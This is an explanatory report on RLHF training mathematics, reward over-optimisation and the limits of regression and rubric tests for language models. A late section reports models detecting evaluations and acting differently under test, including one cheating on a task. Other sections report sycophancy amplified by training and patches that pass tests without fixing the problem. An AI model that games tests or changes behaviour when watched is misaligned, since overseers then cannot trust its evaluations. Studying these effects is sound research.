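*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers fairly similar to those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable if the model being trained strays too far from them. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model could settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

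Each round of training subtracts the penalty from the reward model's scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts $\theta$ slightly. The RLHF Book points out that this trains the model on whole responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning works token by token. A silly opening line therefore lowers the score of the entire reply, and training needs many replies with and without such lines to isolate their effect.

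Reinforcement learning can also damage abilities that the reward model does not measure. InstructGPT got worse on some public language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues countered this by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training.

### How 70 to 30 becomes 69 to 1

The objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised model that can set the probability of every answer separately:

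$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best possible model $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by differentiating the objective with respect to each answer's probability and setting the result to zero.

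For two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the starting model gives A and B equally often and that $\beta$ is 0.2. The reward gap is 0.85, so the exponent is about 4.24 and the odds in favour of A are about 69 to 1. Raters chose A 70% of the time, and the trained model gives it 98.6% of the time. (If one rater had switched to B, the odds would have been 55 to 1.)

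Setting B's reward to zero and A's to 0.85 shows why the optimum is so lopsided.

| How often the model gives A | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 98.6% | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.712 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.709 |

A model that matched the raters' split would miss out on a lot of reward, because it loses 0.85 each time it gives B, however narrowly the raters preferred A. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only works against it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without any penalty, even a 51 to 49 preference would lead the model to give A every time.

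With equal starting odds, the final odds are the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If raters prefer A by 7 to 3, a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2 gives odds of $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1. A coefficient of 1 would reproduce the raters' 7 to 3, and 0.1 would give almost 4,800 to 1. If raters preferred A by only 51 to 49, the model would give A 55% of the time at a coefficient of 0.2.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only once in 100 answers, the same training would raise A to 41%, and if it never gave A, no reward could change that. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, "preference collapse". When they drew two answers at random from a starting model based on Llama-2-7B, the model very often gave one of them nearly all the probability.

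So far A has been a single answer, but it could be any feature that many answers share, such as an opening compliment. If raters disagree at random about compliments, their judgements will largely cancel out. If most of them slightly prefer compliments, that preference is consistent across prompts, and the reward model learns it as a general rule. Reinforcement learning then applies the rule wherever a compliment is possible. A feature that raters prefer in 70% of otherwise equal comparisons can end up in nearly every reply. This can happen even if no rater wanted it, because each rater saw one compliment at a time, and a compliment that is pleasant once may be tiresome in every conversation.

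Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training pressure is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average reward than its other answers. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average. The effect is greatest when the starting model shows the behaviour about half the time, and it almost disappears when the model nearly always or nearly never does.

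Whether such amplification is bad depends on the question, although the mathematics is the same either way. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should not repeat in half its answers. If A is the correct answer and the 30 raters who preferred B missed an error in it, a model that gives A 98.6% of the time is more reliable than its raters. If A and B are both good ways to comfort someone, the model serves those 30 people badly, because it rarely gives the answer they preferred.

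Xiao and colleagues tried to make models match the split in raters' preferences by replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. Their first version also encouraged meaningless text, so they limited the bonus to answers that the starting model was already reasonably likely to produce. This reduced the mismatch by 29% on one model and 41% on another.

Real training does not reach the exact optimum, because developers often stop early and a neural network cannot adjust every answer independently. The second limitation can make the problem worse, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which looks at tasks where answers are either right or wrong. A model that writes one token at a time can learn to produce a single correct answer much more easily than it can learn to spread its probability over all the correct ones, so a small $\beta$ tends to push it towards the single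 answer.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the exact solution so that the reward is on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it drops out. What remains, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, is $s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, a score that comes from the chatbot's own probabilities. It can replace the reward in the reward model's loss:

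$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

The other symbols have the same meanings as before. Training now changes the chatbot directly, raising the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. The changes are largest where the model has the order most wrong. In the two-answer example, the optimum is still 69 to 1, so the amplification remains even without the reward model.

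DPO is simpler and takes less computing power, because the model does not have to write new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which DPO did worse than methods that use a reward model. One possible reason is that DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, and the model's own answers become less like them as training goes on.

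### Combining several reward signals

The simplest way to combine several reward signals is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. For example, a flattering reply might score −0.5 on the main signal, because it is less accurate, and +1 on user approval, while a plain reply scores 0 on both.

If the weights are 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for approval, the flattering reply's total is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and the plain reply scores higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, and the flattering reply scores higher. The two replies tie when approval has a third of the weight. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and $\beta$ is again 0.2, the change in weights raises the flattering reply's share of answers from 27% to 62%, even though nobody has changed their judgement of either reply. OpenAI believes something similar happened in its April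 2025 update, when new signals weakened the one that had been holding sycophancy in check.

Meta tried different weights on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Reward models trained on the judgements of paid annotators supplied those two scores. The third score, from the Love reward model, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so Meta did not literally add up three scores for every reply.)

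In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 model received 9.7% more hearts than the model with no Love reward, and the 0.3 model received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so even the larger increase was from about 10 to about 13 in every 10,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the 0.1 model and 16% for the 0.3 model. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% with no Love reward, 2.0% for the 0.1 model and 2.8% for the 0.3 model, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

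Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only when it is already very helpful. In the invented example, rejecting any reply with a negative main score would exclude the flattering one, whatever the weights.

### Over-optimising an imperfect score

The repeated goodbyes are an example of reward over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so if training pushes its score high enough, the answers start to get worse.

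To measure this, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised chatbots against the smaller models' scores. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

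The gold score rose and then fell, while the score the chatbots were optimising kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve $R = d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $R = d(a - b\log d)$. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score.

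Random error explains part of this. If a score is the true quality plus some error, the highest-scoring answer out of thousands probably has a large error in its favour. If quality and error vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. But random error would only slow the improvement, as Gao and colleagues note, so the decline must have another cause. One likely cause is that the chatbot starts giving kinds of answers that the comparisons never covered, and the reward model can be badly wrong about these.

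In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result. DPO does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

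How far training can safely go depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested how the improvement depends on $M$. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues measured the improvement on 128 prompts that they had kept out of the training. The formula fitted closely, although a plain logarithm did almost as well.

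Because of the logarithm, extra human feedback improves the result slowly. When comparisons are the limiting factor, improving the result by about 40% requires squaring their number, for example from 1,000 to a million. The formula also implies that the allowed distance should grow only with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller distance leaves some of the raters' feedback unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

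Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues used human raters in these experiments, and people are less consistent than a reward model. Both teams could also see the gold score throughout, so they knew when it had peaked. A developer training a real chatbot sees only the imperfect score, which keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. To find the peak, the developer needs new judgements from outside the reward model.

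## What do regression tests catch, and what do they leave out?

Programmers were using regression tests long before language models existed. Suppose a shop's program calculates the last day a customer can return a purchase under a 30-day limit. A programmer writes down a few cases with known answers. A coat bought on 20 January must be returned by 19 February, and one bought on 31 January 2028 by 1 March, because 2028 is a leap year. Whenever anyone changes the program, a computer reruns all the cases in seconds. If the program now gives 20 February for the first coat, the latest change probably caused the error, and the programmer can fix it before a customer sees it.

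This works because the program always gives the same output for the same input, and each case has one correct output. Neither is true of a chatbot. It usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next even if the model hasn't changed. And a request for a short message to a shop has thousands of good answers, so a program can't check the reply by comparing it with a stored one.

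Changes to a language model also have wider effects than changes to ordinary software. A programmer who edits the code for return dates can usually assume that the code for printing receipts still works. Post-training adjusts parameters that affect every answer, so training a model to sound warmer could damage its arithmetic. InstructGPT's drop in scores on public language tests was an early example.

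Developers therefore look at the share of prompts that a model passes, and have to allow for chance. A model that would pass 80% of all prompts of some kind will usually score between 77.5% and 82.5% on a random sample of 1,000, so a new version that scores one point lower than the old one may be no worse.

### What automated tests do well

Automated tests are at their best when a program can recognise a correct answer. Multiple-choice questions qualify, as do the mathematics and coding tasks that developers use for verifiable rewards. A confident tone cannot earn a wrong answer any marks, and the ten-thousandth answer faces the same standard as the first. (The standard can itself be wrong, since some benchmarks contain faulty questions.)

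Regression tests are also good at catching known faults that return. Once someone finds a prompt that makes the model fail, the developer can add it to the test set and check every later version against it.

Automated tests are also cheap to repeat. If a rater needed five minutes to judge each answer, 5,000 answers would take more than 400 hours and cost about $21,000 in wages at Project Lily's minimum rate of $50 an hour. A developer comparing 20 candidate models would pay that 20 times. A program can grade all 20 for little more than the cost of the computing time, and can do so again halfway through training.

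### Negative flips

An average score can rise while some users lose answers they relied on. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 prompts. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 830, but the new one fails 50 that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| **Old model wrong** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
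| **Total** | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The 50 lost successes are the negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of everything the old model got right:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}) = \frac{50}{800} = 6.25\%$$

The average doesn't show these 50 losses because the 80 new successes outnumber them. But a user who has built a spreadsheet or a working routine around one of the 50 sees only that it has stopped working.

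Randomness makes flips harder to count. If a model answers each question in a set correctly 90% of the time, a developer who runs the same model twice will find that about 10% of the first run's successes have flipped in the second. To distinguish regressions from chance, the developer can ask each question many times, or remove the randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token.

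*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) covers six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Sheng and Lu tested the versions before and after each update on six public benchmarks.

Some of the flips are easy to follow. In one problem, a teacher named Judy teaches five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, gave $2,925, which is the result of counting the five weekday classes only once. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

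The table gives the ranges for five of the updates. Sheng and Lu treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was much stronger than the old one.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate-level science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
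| GSM8K | School mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and every one of them had negative flips, which are problems the old version solved and the new one failed. The highest rate came from a small update to Mistral. The old version had solved 449 of the MATH problems, and the new one failed 248 of those, yet the new version's overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

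These rates probably overstate how much ability the models lost, especially on GPQA. The models scored close to 25% there, about what random guessing would get with four options, so many of the old model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The HumanEval rates are rough because each is based on 10 to 17 flips. All these models are small and at least a year and a half old, so larger current models may flip less often.

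### Attempts to predict which answers will flip

A developer who knew in advance which answers were likely to flip could send those prompts to a person, or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signals. One was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others measured how much the two versions differed, such as the probability the old model assigned to the new model's answer.

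Each signal's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that had stayed correct. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1. Low confidence in the new model was a useful signal on MMLU-Pro, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On HumanEval it scored between 0.42 and 0.80, and a score below 0.5 means it ranked the flip as less risky more often than not. Disagreement between the versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics, though the best measure changed from one update to the next. Combining several measures rarely did better than using the best one alone.

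How hard a question was for the old model only partly explains which answers flipped. On multiple-choice questions, the old model's confidence tended to be lower on answers that later flipped, but the link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in code.

All those scores come from prompts that the old model was known to have answered correctly. In real use nobody has that information, and without it the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro.

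Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model. For one Qwen update, this fixed 40% of the flips on GSM8K when they used confidence as the signal, and 27% when they used disagreement. For a Gemma update on HumanEval, using confidence fixed none of the flips and using disagreement fixed 29%. But the old model also gets some prompts wrong that the new one gets right, which cancels much of the benefit. Of the three cases they reported, overall accuracy clearly improved only in the Gemma one, by 1.8 points, and they had picked the signal after seeing the results.

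### A product whose model changed underneath it

Customers who rent a closed model cannot measure most of these signals because they have no access to the model's inner workings. They may also be unable to keep the old version. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how this affected their company, Tursio, which sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries.

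Tursio built its product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI later gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut down that model too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. By then the product was running on more than 100 installations and handling thousands of queries a day, with an average of 33 language model calls per query.

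Tursio had a large set of regression tests, and GPT-4-32k passed all of them. With the same prompts, GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3% and GPT-4.1 passed 98%. Both newer models sometimes invented database columns, and both misread a column called TIMES_LATE, which counts late payments or something similar, as a point in time. GPT-4.5-preview also added messages such as "could not find" to its output, which Tursio's software could not process. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so if a user asked for a trend "over time", it did not sort the results by date unless the prompt told it to.

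Neither model was worse than GPT-4 in general, and OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that prompts written for other models might need changing. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote their prompts with explicit formatting rules, an instruction to infer columns the user had not named, and new examples. GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

The regression tests helped Tursio detect that the change had broken something, locate the failures and confirm the repair. But both scores of 100% partly reflect the method, because the developers adjusted the prompts until the tests passed, first for the old model and then for the new one. Failures could have been more common on questions outside the test set.

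Tripathi and colleagues note that regression tests protect only the current workload, so they built a second set of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of production workloads, to test future models. Easy questions use common database operations. Moderate ones rephrase the easy ones, favouring those that had failed before, and hard ones leave part of the request unstated. If the regression tests later reveal a failure that the 110 questions missed, Tursio extends the set. Software can generate some of the questions, but a person has to check that each one makes sense, and writing questions that cover a customer's data well takes a long time.

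### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Every test in a fixed set checks for a fault that somebody had imagined or already seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly groups fixed tests under "known risks". The company also monitors its models during training and use, and has people or programs probe them for weaknesses.

The hard part of catching some errors is thinking of the test. Counting how many replies contain "bye" takes one line of code, but nobody had much reason to write that line before Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. OpenAI likewise had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

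Writing more prompts by hand helps less than it might, because the same people tend to think of the same kinds of problem. OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written prompts can be narrow and unrepresentative. They see real conversations as a complement, since users bring up situations that a test writer would not.

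An overall score can also hide a fault that the prompts revealed. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example were in Welsh, and that all 50 negative flips were among them. The new model could then answer at most 10 of the 60 Welsh prompts, even though its overall score rose by three points. The developer would see this only after splitting the results by language, which somebody has to decide to do. The same is true of age groups, professions and dialects.

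Many qualities of a reply have no clear pass mark. A program can search for forbidden phrases and count emojis, but a condescending reply may contain neither. Rubrics and AI judges extend automated testing to tone and usefulness, but AI judges also make mistakes.

### What maintainers thought of code that had passed its tests

Automated tests would seem to be best suited to code, because a program can run it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how well test results matched an expert's judgement.

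METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch, or change to the code. An automated grader runs tests on the patched code. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the official code.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

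The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged. This time they accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections were close calls, as they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

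After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were with human work, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers said they rejected some patches mainly for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which tests do not usually measure. They rejected others mainly for breaking a different part of the code or not properly solving the original problem. The tests missed these ordinary bugs because nobody had written tests for those cases.

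The pass rate alone would not show how the mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

The grader seldom made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems. For these projects, failing the tests was strong evidence that a patch was bad, but passing them was much weaker evidence that it was good.

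METR cautions that the 24-point difference does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because a project would normally expect a programmer to supply tests.

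METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but it regards this as weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a margin of error several times larger. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and the gap could be quite different for models from late 2026.

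### Long conversations

The tests described so far mostly check one answer to one prompt, and the answer is usually short, whereas conversations with a chatbot can go on for hours. Sheng and Lu excluded any answer that reached a limit of 256 to 2,048 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

Conversations with several turns are difficult to turn into a fixed test, because what the user types next depends on what the model has just written. Suppose the old model asked which size of coat the customer wanted, and the customer typed "medium". If the new model does not ask, the recorded "medium" makes no sense. A developer can replay the old conversation and test only the final reply, but this does not show how the new model responds after its own earlier mistakes. Alternatively, another model can play the customer, but then the test is only as realistic as that model's imitation of a customer.

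Some faults exist only over many turns. For example, a test of single replies could have passed every one of the Meta chatbot's repeated goodbyes. Small risks also add up. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the user's request at each turn, it will do so at least once in about 40% of 50-turn conversations.

### Rare failures

Suppose a fault occurs in one reply out of 1,000, independently each time, and a developer tests 500 prompts with one reply to each. The chance that the fault never appears is

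$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{500} = 0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If a fault appeared in one of every 1,000 replies, a developer who tested about 500 replies would miss it 61% of the time. A product that gives a million replies a day would produce the fault about 1,000 times a day. The developer would need to test about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing two versions takes far more replies. If an update doubled the error rate from one in 1,000 replies to two in 1,000, the developer would need roughly 24,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

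Automated tests are easy to repeat, so checking 24,000 replies may be practical. But this works only if a program can recognise the fault. If only a careful reader would notice it, someone has to read the replies, and automation no longer saves that work. The test prompts must also resemble real ones. A fault that occurs only when someone pastes in a long legal letter will not show up in replies to short questions, however many are tested.

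### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, included this problem in its December 2026 review, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The review is mainly about oversight of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

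In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of the review. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure when recognition does change behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity. An investigator with these tools reviews transcripts from automated safety audits, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure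 the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test scores for the effect.

The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, which is the reverse of the obvious worry that models behave better under test and make the results look too good. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

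Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that the task was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling a model the true purpose of the test raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the rate. A model that wrongly treats a safety test as a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would have followed in real work.

A small experiment on a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice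 calls it very tentative. The result may also conflict with OpenAI's findings less than it seems to, because a line about measuring behaviour comes close to telling the model what the test is for.

The update from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 appears to have cut cheating by 23 percentage points without the added line and by 46 points with it. If these figures hold up, they are a problem for regression testing, which assumes that the old and new models treat a test in the same way.

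## How do people write and repair the automated tests?

People choose the prompts for an automated test, write its reference answers or criteria, and decide how many points each criterion is worth. If an AI judge does the grading, they also have to check that it applies the criteria as their author meant them. Subject experts, including the Mercor contractors described earlier, do much of this work.

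### From an expert's draft to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot: "My father takes warfarin and his back hurts. Can he have ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding. (The question, the rubric and the replies below are all invented.)

A physician first writes a single criterion that the reply should warn about bleeding and suggest something safer. If a reply did only one of these, it would be unclear how to judge it. So the physician splits the criterion in two, adds another for referral and a penalty for a dangerous mistake, and assigns points to each.

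| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends checking with a pharmacist or the father's clinic | +3 | No | No |
| States or implies that an occasional ibuprofen is safe for him | −6 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **13** | **7** |

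Reply A warns about bleeding and recommends paracetamol. Reply B is the same but adds at the end that one ibuprofen with food won't hurt.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, describe how HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, turns such totals into scores. It divides the total by the most points a reply could earn, which here is 8 + 5 + 3 = 16:

$$\text{Reply A} = \frac{8+5}{16} \approx 81\% \qquad \text{Reply B} = \frac{8+5-6}{16} \approx 44\%$$

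A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

The weights are medical judgements. With these weights, a reply that only warns about bleeding earns 8 points, the same as a reply that suggests taking paracetamol and consulting a pharmacist but doesn't mention bleeding. A physician who thinks the warning matters more has to raise its weight.

The physician should also grade some replies by hand and compare the results with the judge's. Suppose the first criterion had been "Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding". One judge might pass Reply B for its opening, for a score of 44%, and another might fail it for its last sentence, for a score of −6%. The wording in the table avoids this disagreement, because Reply B plainly states the risk.

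But the rubric still misses dosing errors. A hypothetical Reply C matches Reply A, except that it tells the father to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to eight times a day. That is up to 8 grams a day, twice the usual adult limit. Reply C scores 81% because no criterion mentions the dose.

### HealthBench and its successor

HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 conversations. OpenAI produced them partly with models and partly through people who tried to make a model fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each one.

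OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians. The model scored 0.709 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the model agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, and that physicians agreed with one another within the same range.

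So the grader is about as good as a physician at predicting another physician's decision, but that standard is not very high, because physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Test writers could prevent some disagreement by adding the missing details, though these problems explain only about 3% of the variation.

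The check also covered only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations, and not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Graders can differ more on these specific criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that another model, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 of 0.698 on the shared criteria, compared with 0.672 for physicians. On the specific criteria, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1. Changing the grader can therefore change a HealthBench score even if the answers stay the same.

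In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries, and that replies written by physicians scored 43.7%. GPT-5.4 scored higher, even though the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A physician's short, correct reply can lose points for what it leaves out, so a low score does not necessarily mean the medical advice was bad. Length can also affect the scores automated graders give, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts for this.

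OpenAI continues to turn physicians' feedback into new rubrics. Its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model replies, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company also asked physicians to write replies and had a separate panel of physicians compare them with its models' replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' replies. This result gives some support to the rubric scores, although OpenAI ran both the comparison and the rubric tests.

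### Errors that no criterion covers

Reply C's overdose is typical of what medical rubrics miss. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model to insert one medical error into each of a set of replies by OpenAI's o3 model. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or a patient's care.

Farrow and colleagues then graded both versions with the tests' rubrics, and the most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original reply won 60% of the time under HealthBench's rubrics, compared with the 50% expected by chance. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so it covers fewer of the facts that an error could change.

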